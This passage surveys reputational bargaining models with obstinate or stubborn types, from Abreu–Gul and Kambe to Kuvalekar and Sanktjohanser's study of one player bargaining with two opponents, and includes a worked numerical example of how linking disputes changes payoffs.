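Abreu and Gul's obstinate types have fixed demands, like the committed low type in the price-offer game. In Shiro Kambe's model, both players choose their demands freely, and each then becomes committed to hers with a known probability. A demand can't signal obstinacy because the player chooses it before she knows whether she will be obstinate. In the equilibrium without randomisation, the demands are exactly compatible and the players agree at once. With equal priors, they again split the surplus 2/3 to 1/3.

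Anna Sanktjohanser changes the timing so that players know from the start whether they are stubborn. A stubborn player can choose any demand but must then stick to it. The demand now reveals something about the player, and Fanning and Wolitzky report that almost any payoffs can arise in equilibrium. As with the strategic low type, the normal type no longer has a fixed standard to copy, because the stubborn type chooses what to commit to.

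*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) removes private types. In each period, two players bargain over a perishable good, and each either stays flexible or pays a cost to commit to a demand of at least half of it. Both players can see these choices, and neither has a reputation to build.

### One reputation and two opponents

A player may have to defend the same reputation in several disputes. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) study a central player who bargains with two opponents at the same time. She is obstinate either in both disputes or in neither, and everyone sees all concessions. If she gives way to one opponent, the other learns that she is not obstinate, so in equilibrium she gives way to both at once.

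Suppose each dispute is over a surplus of 1 and everyone demands 0.6. The central player is obstinate with probability 0.02, the strong opponent with probability 0.04 and the weak one with probability 0.01. All three are equally patient. In separate negotiations, the strong opponent would expect a payoff of 0.50 and the weak one 0.40. The central player would expect 0.40 from the strong opponent and 0.50 from the weak one, or 0.90 in total.

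When the disputes are linked, the strong opponent waits at first. If the central player concedes now, she loses her chance to win the other dispute, but holding out delays both settlements. To keep her willing to wait, the weak opponent must concede twice as fast as he would in a separate negotiation. His reputation therefore grows twice as fast, and he no longer needs to concede at the start. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's equilibrium with these numbers, the central player's payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the strong opponent's from 0.50 to about 0.44, while the weak opponent still gets 0.40.

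If the dispute with the strong opponent is worth 3 instead of 1, the central player gives way to both opponents at the start with probability 0.29, which raises the weak opponent's payoff to about 0.46.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that linking the disputes never helps the central player, and that it changes payoffs only if one of her opponents is the most likely of the three to be obstinate. Her loss doesn't disappear as obstinate types become rare. In the example, the payoffs depend only on the ratios of the three priors, so dividing all of them by a thousand would leave her payoff at 0.80.
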